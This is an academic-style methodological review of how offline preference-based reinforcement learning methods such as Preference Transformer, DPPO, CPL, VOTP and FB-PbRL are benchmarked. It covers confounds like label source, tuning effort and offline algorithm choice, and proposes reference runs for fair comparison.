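Exploratory data still have gaps. In Pointmass, the agent starts in the top-left room, and the recordings seldom reach the bottom-right room. Yang and colleagues' method, which uses preference labels, scored 927 on the top-left goal and only 6 on the bottom-right one. Jajoo and colleagues found a similar pattern with the true reward. Their three trained methods scored between 890 and 944 on the top-left goal and between 123 and 273 on the bottom-right one. A low score on the bottom-right goal is therefore weak evidence about the quality of a reward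 model.

Pointmass also has very sparse rewards. Yang and colleagues let their scripted teacher label pairs as ties in the other environments, but in Pointmass nearly every pair would have been a tie. They made the teacher choose the segment with the higher return, however small the difference, so many of the labels may reflect differences that hardly matter.

The data may also be too poor for the offline algorithm. On the walker's running task, five existing preference methods scored between 89 and 96 out of about 1,000, although they use labels in very different ways. Scores this close may mean that the methods share a limit unrelated to the reward. The data allow a higher score, since Yang and colleagues' method reached 504 by learning a representation of the environment before using any labels. Training each offline algorithm on the true reward would show how much of the shortfall comes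 from the algorithm.

### When the score and the labels disagree

Even on an informative dataset, the final score usually comes from the true reward, but human labellers may have followed other criteria. Yang and colleagues checked the human labels that Kim and colleagues had collected for Adroit's pen-twirling task. The labels contradicted the true reward in 60% of pairs from the human recordings and 55% from the cloned ones.

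Random mistakes do not fully explain what they call label noise. A labeller who tossed a coin would contradict the reward about half the time. With 100 pairs, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a disagreement rate of 55% is consistent with coin tossing and 60% is slightly worse. The labellers may instead have judged something that the reward does not measure, such as how steadily the hand holds the pen.

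Policies trained on these labels nevertheless scored 70 and 89, on a scale where the reference expert scores 100. A reward model that only reproduced the labels should be of little use by this measure. Perhaps the labels and the reward disagree mainly about pairs that are nearly equal, or perhaps a policy can learn from the recordings with little help from a reward. Training with a reward of zero would help decide between these explanations.

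Researchers can avoid a mismatch between labellers' preferences and the simulator's reward by choosing tasks on which the reward measures what labellers want. In the study by Shin and colleagues, participants knew which goal the ball should reach, and the true reward measured the ball's distance from that goal. But such tasks leave out goals that are hard to write as a formula, which are the main reason for using preferences.

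#### Policies that beat the true reward

A learned reward can apparently lead to better results than the true reward. On button-press-topdown-wall, LiRE succeeded in 79% of attempts, compared with 56% for training with the true reward. If the reported spreads are across the six seeds, the difference is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

One reason may be that Meta-World gives partial reward for progress, but the benchmark score counts only completed tasks. As an invented example, suppose one policy always hovers near the button and earns 8 per step. Another presses it in half its attempts, earning 10 per step in those and 5 in the others. The first policy has the higher average reward, 8 against 7.5, but never succeeds. A learned reward that exaggerates the difference between good and excellent segments could favour the second policy.

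A learned reward may also be easier for the algorithm to use. Offline algorithms do not find the best policy for a reward, because they are limited by their data and settings. A learned reward that gives clearer guidance at each step can therefore lead to a better policy than the true reward, even if the same behaviour scores highest under both. LiRE's experiments used IQL settings taken from locomotion tasks, so the 56% achieved with the true reward is the result of one configuration, and other settings might do better.

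Some apparent wins are probably due to chance. Shin and colleagues scaled scores on the "complete" kitchen data so that the result with the true reward was 100. Selection by information gain scored 159 and selection by disagreement scored 105. When they used the interquartile mean of the same three runs, the order reversed, with information gain at 103 and disagreement at 139.

A score of 100 on such a scale is therefore a reference point and not a ceiling.

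#### Other ways to judge a policy

Counting the wanted behaviour, as Shin and colleagues did for CartPole, gives a number that anyone can reproduce. However, the researcher has to write the counting rule, which amounts to a second reward function and can leave things out in the same way. In the spinning tasks, the pole was supposed to turn as fast as possible, but the rule checks only the direction of the spin and whether the cart is in view, so a slow spin counts as much as a fast one. If a rule captured everything that people wanted, the researcher could also have used it as the reward.

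**Asking people to judge the finished policies** avoids this problem, and works for qualities such as how natural a walk looks. But it is expensive, and a later paper with other evaluators cannot repeat it exactly. Small panels also give weak evidence. If two policies are equally good and five people choose between them independently, all five will agree about 6% of the time. The evaluators should not know which method produced which policy or be the people who designed the methods.

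**Checking the reward model on held-out labels** takes little work and needs neither a simulator nor the true reward. The researcher sets some labelled pairs aside and measures how often the model picks the preferred segment. Unlike evaluation with the true reward, this tests whether the model agrees with the labellers. However, a more accurate reward model does not always produce a better policy. Shin and colleagues report both reward-model accuracy and policy performance for five ways of choosing pairs on Maze2D's medium maze, with scripted labels. "Dropout" here means that one network with randomly disabled units replaces the group of reward models.

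| How the pairs were chosen | Accuracy on held-out pairs | Policy score |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 68.6% | 71.6 |
| Disagreement, several models | 78.3% | 86.4 |
| Information gain, several models | 82.4% | 71.0 |
| Disagreement, dropout | 79.5% | 52.6 |
| Information gain, dropout | 75.6% | 44.4 |

The most and least accurate reward models led to almost the same policy score, and the correlation between accuracy and score across the five rows is close to zero. Five rows with three seeds each are too few to prove that accuracy is useless, but measuring accuracy cannot replace testing the policy.

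Accuracy counts every pair equally, including easy comparisons between two bad segments. The policy depends much more on how the reward model rates the best behaviour, because that is what the offline algorithm is designed to find. A model can order nearly all the recorded segments correctly and still overrate one corner of the maze, and the policy will then move the ball there instead of to the goal.

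## Running a fair comparison of preference-based methods

Even on a dataset where the learned reward matters, one method may outperform another because of its offline algorithm, its network size or the number of labels it receives, rather than how it learns from preferences. Some methods do not learn a reward, so they cannot use the same offline algorithm as the others.

### What the methods learn

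The plain method learns a reward for each step, adds up the rewards in each segment and uses the Bradley–Terry model to compare the sums. An offline algorithm then trains on the recordings, relabelled with the learned rewards.

In Preference Transformer, from Kim and colleagues, the reward at each step can depend on everything that came before it in the segment. A weighted sum replaces the plain one:

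$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} w_t\, \hat r_t$$

The reward r̂ₜ depends on steps 1 to t, while the weight wₜ depends on the whole segment, and the weights add up to 1. Suppose an ant earns 1, 1 and −5 over three steps because it flips over at the end. Equal weights give −1, but weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give −3.8, which suits a labeller who cares mostly about the flip. Kim and colleagues plotted the weights for two AntMaze segments and found peaks where the ant turned towards the goal or flipped. The recordings are relabelled with r̂ₜ alone, without the weights. The policy's only input is the current state, so part of this reward can't be predicted from that input.

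*Inverse Preference Learning* (2023) has no separate reward network. A Q-value is the reward for a step plus the discounted value of the next state, so a Q-function implies a reward:

$$r(s,a) = Q(s,a) - \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[V(s')]$$

The implied reward is Q(s, a) − γV(s′), where V(s′) is the value of the next state under the current policy. With a Q-value of 50, a next-state value of 49 and γ = 0.99, the implied reward is 50 − 48.51 = 1.49. The algorithm feeds these implied rewards into the preference model and adjusts the Q-function until they fit the labels. It also moves the Q-function towards the values of the best policy. The implied reward changes during training, which sometimes makes learning less stable than with a fixed reward.

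DPPO, from An and colleagues, fits the policy to preferences. It measures the distance d between a policy and a segment as the average distance between the actions the policy would take and the recorded ones. If the labeller preferred segment 1, training maximises

$$\log \frac{e^{-d_1}}{e^{-d_1} + e^{-\lambda d_2}}$$

With λ = 1, only the difference between the distances would matter, and the policy could move equally far away from both segments without lowering the score. A smaller λ prevents this. For distances of 0.2 to the preferred segment and 0.5 to the rejected one, the score with λ = 0.5 is −0.67, and it falls to −0.94 if both distances grow by 1. With λ = 0, the rejected segment would have no effect, and the policy would only imitate the preferred ones. DPPO has no reward model, but it trains a network to predict labels and uses it to label pairs from the rest of the recordings.

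*Contrastive Preference Learning* (2023), or CPL, assumes that people judge *regret*, meaning how far a segment's actions fall short of the best ones. Suppose neither of two ants reaches the goal, but one walks towards it and the other walks away. Their returns are equal, but the first has less regret. If the learning objective also rewards some randomness in the policy, an action's advantage over the usual value of its state is proportional to the logarithm of its probability under the best policy. CPL can therefore put the policy itself into the preference model. Leaving out discounting,

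$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\alpha L_1}}{e^{\alpha L_1} + e^{\alpha L_2}}, \qquad L_i = \sum_t \log \pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)$$

where α is a constant. With α = 1, e^L is the product of the probabilities of the recorded actions. If these are 0.5 and 0.4 in one two-step segment and 0.5 and 0.1 in the other, the products are 0.2 and 0.05, and the first segment wins with a probability of 0.8. Training is ordinary supervised learning. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (2025) builds on a version that also penalises departures from a reference policy.

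FB-PbRL, which Yang and colleagues tested on exploratory data, does much of its learning before it sees any labels. It trains two networks, F and B, whose product estimates how often the agent will later visit each state. Multiplying those visits by the rewards gives the Q-value:

$$Q(s,a) \approx F(s,a,z)^\top z, \qquad z = \mathbb{E}_{\text{data}}[B(s)\, r(s)]$$

The vector z, which has 50 or 100 numbers, therefore stands for the task. Without rewards the method cannot compute z, so it searches for a z that resembles the preferred segments more than the rejected ones:

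$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{\cos(z, z_1)}}{e^{\cos(z, z_1)} + e^{\cos(z, z_2)}}$$

Here z₁ and z₂ are the averages of B over the two segments. The method then also uses the labels to fine-tune the networks. Yang and colleagues derive the formula from the Bradley–Terry model with a reward that is linear in B, so the search for z is close to fitting a simple reward model on features learned beforehand, although they describe it as learning without a reward model.

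| Method | What the labels train | Use of the unlabelled recordings |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | A reward for each step | Offline RL after relabelling |
| Preference Transformer | A reward that depends on earlier steps | Offline RL after relabelling |
| Inverse Preference Learning | A Q-function that implies a reward | More training data for the Q-function |
| DPPO | A label predictor, and through it the policy | A source of pairs for the predictor to label |
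| CPL | The policy | Optional: training a clone as a starting point |
| FB-PbRL | A task vector, plus changes to the networks | Training the networks before any labels |

### Keeping the rest of the experiment equal

#### Recordings and test environment

An and colleagues left AntMaze out of their main results because of a bug. In the recordings, the goal changes from one episode to the next, but the official test environment always uses the same goal. They corrected the environment and retested three methods that use the true reward. On the medium "play" maze, the score fell from 62.0 to 1.5 for IQL, from 44.7 to 9.8 for CQL, and from 48.7 to 10.5 for behavior cloning on the best 10% of episodes. IQL went from first place to last, though the training data was the same. A new method tested in one version could appear to beat a baseline tested in the other.

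#### Labels and feedback budget

The source of the labels can change a score more than the choice of method does. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) introduced VOTP, which extends a few labels to thousands of other pairs. On Walker2d's medium-expert data, VOTP scored 108.1 with scripted labels and 90.8 with human ones. Scripted labels may also favour some methods, because a scripted teacher adds up rewards, as the plain reward model assumes, whereas CPL assumes that labellers judge regret.

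The number of labels also matters. An and colleagues reran Preference Transformer on Walker2d's medium-replay data with 100 of the 500 available labels. It scored 43.3, compared with 71.3 in the original paper. DPPO scored 50.9, which beat the rerun but not the published result. On Hopper's medium-replay data, DPPO's score of 73.2 also fell between the rerun's 59.7 and the published 84.5. The Hopper rerun used all 500 labels, so fewer labels don't fully explain why the reruns scored below the published results. It helps to check both the rerun and the published score of a baseline.

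A method's lead with few labels may disappear with more. Luu and colleagues report that the plain method needs about 50 to 100 labels on D4RL and about 1,000 on Meta-World to match a policy trained on the true reward.

Papers also count labels differently. *PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses no human labels on the target task but learns from labels on other tasks. A useful label budget lists the labels from every task and any outside data used for pretraining.

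The same number of pairs can cover very different amounts of behaviour. Yang and colleagues used 2,000 pairs in two settings. In the first, the pairs use 200-step segments and can cover up to 800,000 recorded steps. In the second, the pairs reuse 400 segments of 25 steps, or 10,000 steps in total. Over the same 16 tasks, FB-PbRL averaged 701 in the first setting and 668 in the second, so the smaller coverage lowered its score only slightly. A method that has to learn a reward from scratch might lose more.

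#### Segment length and ties

Segment length alone can produce a gain, even between two runs of the same method. When Yang and colleagues shortened the segments from 200 steps to 100, the average return of FB-PbRL on four walker tasks rose from 763 to 809. The increase came from one task, flipping, where the return rose from 606 to 806. The shorter setting had only three seeds.

A "5%" rule for ties can refer to different thresholds in different papers. LiRE's scripted teacher labels two segments a tie if their returns differ by less than 5% of the highest possible return, while Yang and colleagues use 5% of the average return in the dataset. For 200-step segments with a maximum reward of 1 per step and an average reward of 0.1 per step, the thresholds are 10 and 1, respectively.

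Methods also handle ties differently. Kim and colleagues train the model towards a probability of one half for a tied pair. FB-PbRL's algorithm adds the pair in both orders, which gives the same target but twice the weight. Other methods drop ties. These choices can matter, since ties affected some of the results in *B-Pref*.

#### Offline algorithm, networks and added components

An and colleagues trained policies on Preference Transformer's rewards with two offline algorithms, IQL and CQL. On the "mixed" kitchen data, the IQL policy scored 48.0 and the CQL policy scored 12.3. With the true reward, the scores were 50.6 and 10.7, so the algorithm accounts for nearly all of the difference. A paper that paired a new reward model with IQL and an old one with CQL could therefore report a fourfold improvement even if the two reward models were equally good.

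Kim and colleagues avoided this problem by using the same labels and IQL settings for all three of their reward models, but the networks differed in size. *Inverse Preference Learning* lists 2,942,218 parameters for Preference Transformer and 508,746 for the LSTM model, so some of Preference Transformer's advantage could come from its size. Yang and colleagues checked the effect of size in OPPO, an older method that also represents the task as a vector. They enlarged its vector to match their own and found no consistent improvement.

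A new method may include a component that would also improve the methods it is compared with. DPPO's label predictor has an extra term that discourages different predictions for two segments that overlap almost completely. On the two kitchen datasets, DPPO averaged 51.0 and Preference Transformer with IQL averaged 44.1. Adding the same term to Preference Transformer raised its average to 49.4, closing most of the gap. The 49.4 average should be treated with some caution because the paper lists the same mean and standard deviation for both datasets. On the pen tasks, the term closed only about four points of a 28-point gap.

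#### Tuning effort

Luu and colleagues reran the published code of the competing methods with the same ten labels. They searched six combinations of settings for DPPO and four for LiRE, but used the defaults for Inverse Preference Learning and FTB. FTB generates improved behaviour with a diffusion model and takes about two days to train. For their own method, VOTP, they list two or three values of its main threshold per benchmark. The search doesn't clearly favour VOTP, but its lead over the two untuned methods is weaker evidence that it performs better.

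For the Adroit pen task, Yang and colleagues changed the architecture of FB-PbRL because the usual version did poorly, and compared the modified version with DPPO scores copied from An and colleagues. On a Meta-World button task with human labels, they reran LiRE and got 70.0, against 71.2 for FB-PbRL. The LiRE paper had reported 91 with ranked lists, though the experiments may not have used the same 200 labels.

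### Tuning without the hidden reward

A researcher who trains eight versions of a preference method and keeps the one with the highest true return has used the reward that the method is supposed to work without.

This choice of one option out of eight can convey up to three bits of information, while a preference label conveys at most one. Three bits are negligible next to 2,000 labels but a substantial addition to ten. They are also unusually valuable because they concern the finished policy directly.

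Labels can't provide some of this information. For example, they can't show whether the constant offset in a learned reward will lead Hopper to stay upright or fall, but one test in the simulator can.

The effect of tuning on true returns varies in size. Yang and colleagues set the weight of FB-PbRL's preference loss to 100 because it gave the best true returns. On the four walker tasks, the average return was 734 with a weight of 10, 763 with 100 and 738 with 1,000. These averages differ by less than 30 points, while FB-PbRL led the best earlier method by about 510, so tuning the weight does not explain its lead. A difference of 30 points could still change which method wins a closer comparison.

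There are several alternatives, each with a drawback:

- **Tune on other tasks.** D4RL recommends this, but the settings may not suit the new tasks.
- **Use held-out labels.** These help to decide when to stop training a reward model, but they cannot detect a bad constant, and accuracy on them is a poor guide to the final policy.
- **Ask labellers to compare finished policies.** Kim and colleagues did this for evaluation, with anonymised episodes from agents trained on different rewards. The evaluators skipped pairs in which both agents failed. The same procedure could choose settings, but it requires running the policies, and its labels belong in the feedback budget.
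- **Estimate the return from the recordings.** Fitted Q evaluation can do this with the learned reward, but any mistake in that reward carries over to the estimate.

If researchers do tune in the simulator, they should give every method and baseline the same number of trials and report that number.

### Four reference runs

A preference method's score is hard to interpret without four other runs on the same data:

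1. **Behaviour cloning** shows what imitation achieves without any reward.
2. **A trivial reward**, such as zero or random numbers, shows what the offline algorithm achieves without any information from the labels.
3. **A plain reward model** with the same labels and the same offline algorithm shows what the standard method achieves.
4. **The true reward** with the same offline algorithm shows roughly what a good reward model could achieve.

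The clone is especially important for methods such as DPPO, which themselves imitate recorded actions. An and colleagues also tested a selective clone that copies the 10% of episodes with the highest return under Preference Transformer's reward. They write that DPPO beat it on every task, but in their table the selective clone scored 53.4 on the "partial" kitchen data and DPPO scored 49.4.

The last three runs give a scale. If the trivial reward scores 40, the plain model 60 and the true reward 90, a new method that scores 75 has covered 70% of the distance from the trivial reward to the true one. It has also closed half of the gap that the plain model left. Three other patterns need a different reading:

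- If the trivial and true rewards score about the same, the dataset cannot show whether a method learned anything.
- If the plain model already matches the true reward, there is little room for improvement at this budget.
- If the plain model scores below the trivial reward, its learned reward is doing harm. A new method can then beat it without learning anything useful, so the trivial reward becomes the score to beat.

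DPPO and CPL have no place to insert a true reward. Training them on a very large number of error-free scripted labels is a substitute, and it shows how well they perform when the number and accuracy of labels are not limiting. Luu and colleagues ran a similar test for VOTP and called it the "oracle".

### VOTP: ten labels and a video model

VOTP starts with ten labelled pairs and generates labels for many more:

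1. It renders each segment as a video and converts it to a vector with S3D, a network trained on a large collection of videos of everyday human activities.
2. It takes an unlabelled pair and matches its two segments to the 20 labelled ones. The matching is an *optimal transport* plan, which spreads a fixed amount of weight over the possible matches so that similar segments get most of it.
3. It uses the matches to decide which unlabelled segment is more like the preferred ones, and discards the pair if the evidence is weak.
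4. It trains an ordinary reward model on the original and generated labels, then runs IQL.

For one labelled pair, in which B beat A, and an unlabelled pair C and D, the score is

$$S = 2\,(\mu_{AC}\,\mu_{BD} - \mu_{AD}\,\mu_{BC})$$

where μ is the weight of each match. If the weights are 0.4 for A–C and B–D and 0.1 for A–D and B–C, then S = 2 × (0.16 − 0.01) = 0.3. The maximum is 0.5, so the normalised score is 0.6. It is positive, so D wins. With more labelled pairs, the method adds up their contributions.

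Luu and colleagues drew 10,000 unlabelled pairs from each D4RL dataset and 50,000 from each Meta-World dataset. They checked the generated labels against the true reward on seven of the eight datasets. The labels were more than 90% accurate on six and 67% accurate on the seventh, *sweep-into*, where the arm pushes a puck into a hole. The original labels were scripted except on Hopper's medium-replay data, where the team used human labels because even large numbers of scripted ones had not worked for any of the methods.

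The table below combines all four reference runs, which the paper includes but not in one table. "Trivial" is the better of the zero and random rewards. All results are averages over five seeds.

| Dataset | Clone | Trivial | Plain model | VOTP | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium-replay | 33.7 | 48.2 | 36.5 | 91.1 | 87.5 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 55.1 | 67.8 | 89.1 | 105.7 | 104.5 |
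| Walker2d, medium-replay | 19.2 | 47.3 | 32.4 | 66.3 | 72.6 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | 100.4 | 100.7 | 103.4 | 108.1 | 109.9 |
| Door-open | 57.5 | 59.6 | 36.8 | 84.0 | 79.2 |
| Drawer-open | 61.5 | 61.0 | 36.0 | 71.2 | 83.2 |
| Plate-slide | 39.1 | 38.4 | 15.2 | 57.6 | 56.0 |
| Sweep-into | 49.3 | 48.8 | 36.0 | 57.6 | 65.6 |

VOTP beats the trivial reward on every dataset. The strongest evidence comes from the two Hopper datasets, where it leads by 43 and 38 points. The Walker2d medium-expert dataset provides little evidence because the trivial and true rewards score only nine points apart.

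On the four Meta-World tasks, VOTP averages 67.6 and the plain model 31.0, but this 37-point gap seems to overstate how much VOTP helps. IQL averages 52.0 with the trivial reward, which uses no labels, so VOTP's ten labels and video model add only about 16 points. On three of the four tasks, the plain model scored lower than the true reward with its sign reversed.

One reason may be overfitting. The listed settings for Meta-World are 20,000 updates with 32 pairs each, so a plain model would be trained on each of its ten pairs about 64,000 times. Stopping earlier might have made it a stronger baseline.

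The same problem affects the other competing methods. Of the 64 scores Luu and colleagues report for eight competing methods on eight datasets, 36 are lower than the score with a reward of zero. CPL averages 26.8 on D4RL, about half of behaviour cloning's 52.1. It trains its policy directly on labelled behaviour, and ten pairs contain only 20 segments, which is very little for that purpose. These results are useful for someone who has ten labels, but they are weak evidence about how the methods would rank with several hundred.

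The oracle uses scripted labels for all the extra pairs. It averages 92.4 on D4RL, almost the same as VOTP's 92.8, so better labels would probably not help VOTP much there. On Meta-World, the oracle's four scores average 73.1, although the paper reports an average of 80.1.

A small test on a real robot arm supports the same conclusion. In ten attempts at each of two tasks, VOTP succeeded 8 times on the first and 7 on the second, compared with 5 and 5 for the plain model and 2 and 4 for the clone.

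### FB-PbRL: 2,000 labels and exploratory data

Yang and colleagues tested FB-PbRL on 16 DeepMind Control tasks, with 2,000 scripted labels for each. The table shows average returns over four tasks per environment, computed from the individual task scores where the paper gives them. The third column shows an ablation that keeps FB-PbRL's pretrained networks but fine-tunes them with an ordinary reward model.

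| Environment | Best earlier method | Reward model on FB networks | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheetah | 313 (LiRE) | 537 | 622 |
| Walker | 254 (OPRL) | 601 | 763 |
| Quadruped | 631 (OPRL) | 714 | 847 |
| Pointmass | 337 (OPRL) | not reported | 571 |

FB-PbRL has the highest average in all four environments. On the quadruped tasks, using 200 labeled pairs instead of 2,000 lowered its average by only about 10%.

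In the ablation by Yang and colleagues, an ordinary reward model combined with the FB networks beats every earlier method in the three environments tested. This combination accounts for about 70% of FB-PbRL's lead on the cheetah and walker tasks and nearly 40% on the quadruped. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from the pretraining and the different policy learner, and less from the new way of using labels.

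FB-PbRL also has a wider policy network, with 1,024 units in its hidden layer, while the IQL networks used by OPRL and LiRE have 256 per layer. It took about 69 hours of computing time for the four walker tasks, compared with 44 for OPRL, though later tasks in the same environment can reuse the pretraining.

Yang and colleagues do not report results for a behavior-cloned policy or a trivial reward on these tasks, but they compare FB-PbRL with a version of the FB method that receives true rewards for 10,000 steps. On the quadruped, the version with true rewards averaged 562, while FB-PbRL, with labels covering the same number of steps, averaged 826. This does not show that labels are more informative than rewards, because FB-PbRL fine-tunes its networks for each task and the other version does not. A fair comparison would need a run that applies the same fine-tuning with the true reward, which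 they do not report.

### Why the two results cannot share a table

| | VOTP | FB-PbRL |
|---|---|---|
| Main recordings | D4RL mixtures and replay data; Meta-World | Agents exploring without a task |
| Labels per task | 10, mostly scripted | 2,000, scripted |
| Segment length | 100 steps (D4RL), 64 (Meta-World) | 200 steps |
| Outside data | A pretrained video network | None |
| Policy learner | IQL | Its own, based on F and z |
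| Score | Normalised return or success rate | Return out of about 1,000 |

Rescaling the scores would fix only the last row. Both papers use LiRE as a baseline, but each method's lead over LiRE cannot be used to rank the two new methods, because LiRE's strength as a baseline changes with the test conditions. VOTP scored about 1.1 times as much as LiRE on D4RL, and FB-PbRL scored about 2.7 times as much on the DeepMind Control tasks. LiRE was trained on ten labels and recordings with plenty of good behaviour in one paper, and on 2,000 labels and exploratory recordings in the other.

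VOTP and FB-PbRL could be compared directly by training both on the same 200 labelled pairs from the same recordings. Luu and colleagues varied the number of labels from 5 to 1,000, depending on the benchmark, and Yang and colleagues used as few as 200. VOTP would need rendered videos of the DeepMind Control data, and FB-PbRL would need pretraining on D4RL. The comparison should also include IQL and FB-PbRL's policy learner, each trained with the true reward, to show how much of any difference comes from the policy learner.

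### From control tasks to language models

Developers also use preference labels to train language models. An and colleagues tried DPPO on one with 1.3 billion parameters and compared it with PPO, a standard online algorithm that maximises the output of a learned reward model. People preferred the DPPO model's answers to the original model's for 69.7% of 300 prompts, and the PPO model's answers to the original model's for 66.7%. The difference is less than one standard error.

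The experiment shows that DPPO can work on text, but it does not test whether a ranking from control tasks carries over to language models. The control experiments did not include PPO, and DPPO itself also changed. The language version learned from text that the model wrote during training, and it replaced λ with a penalty for departing from the original model. A proper test would rank several methods on control tasks, then rank the same methods on a language model with equal labels and tuning.
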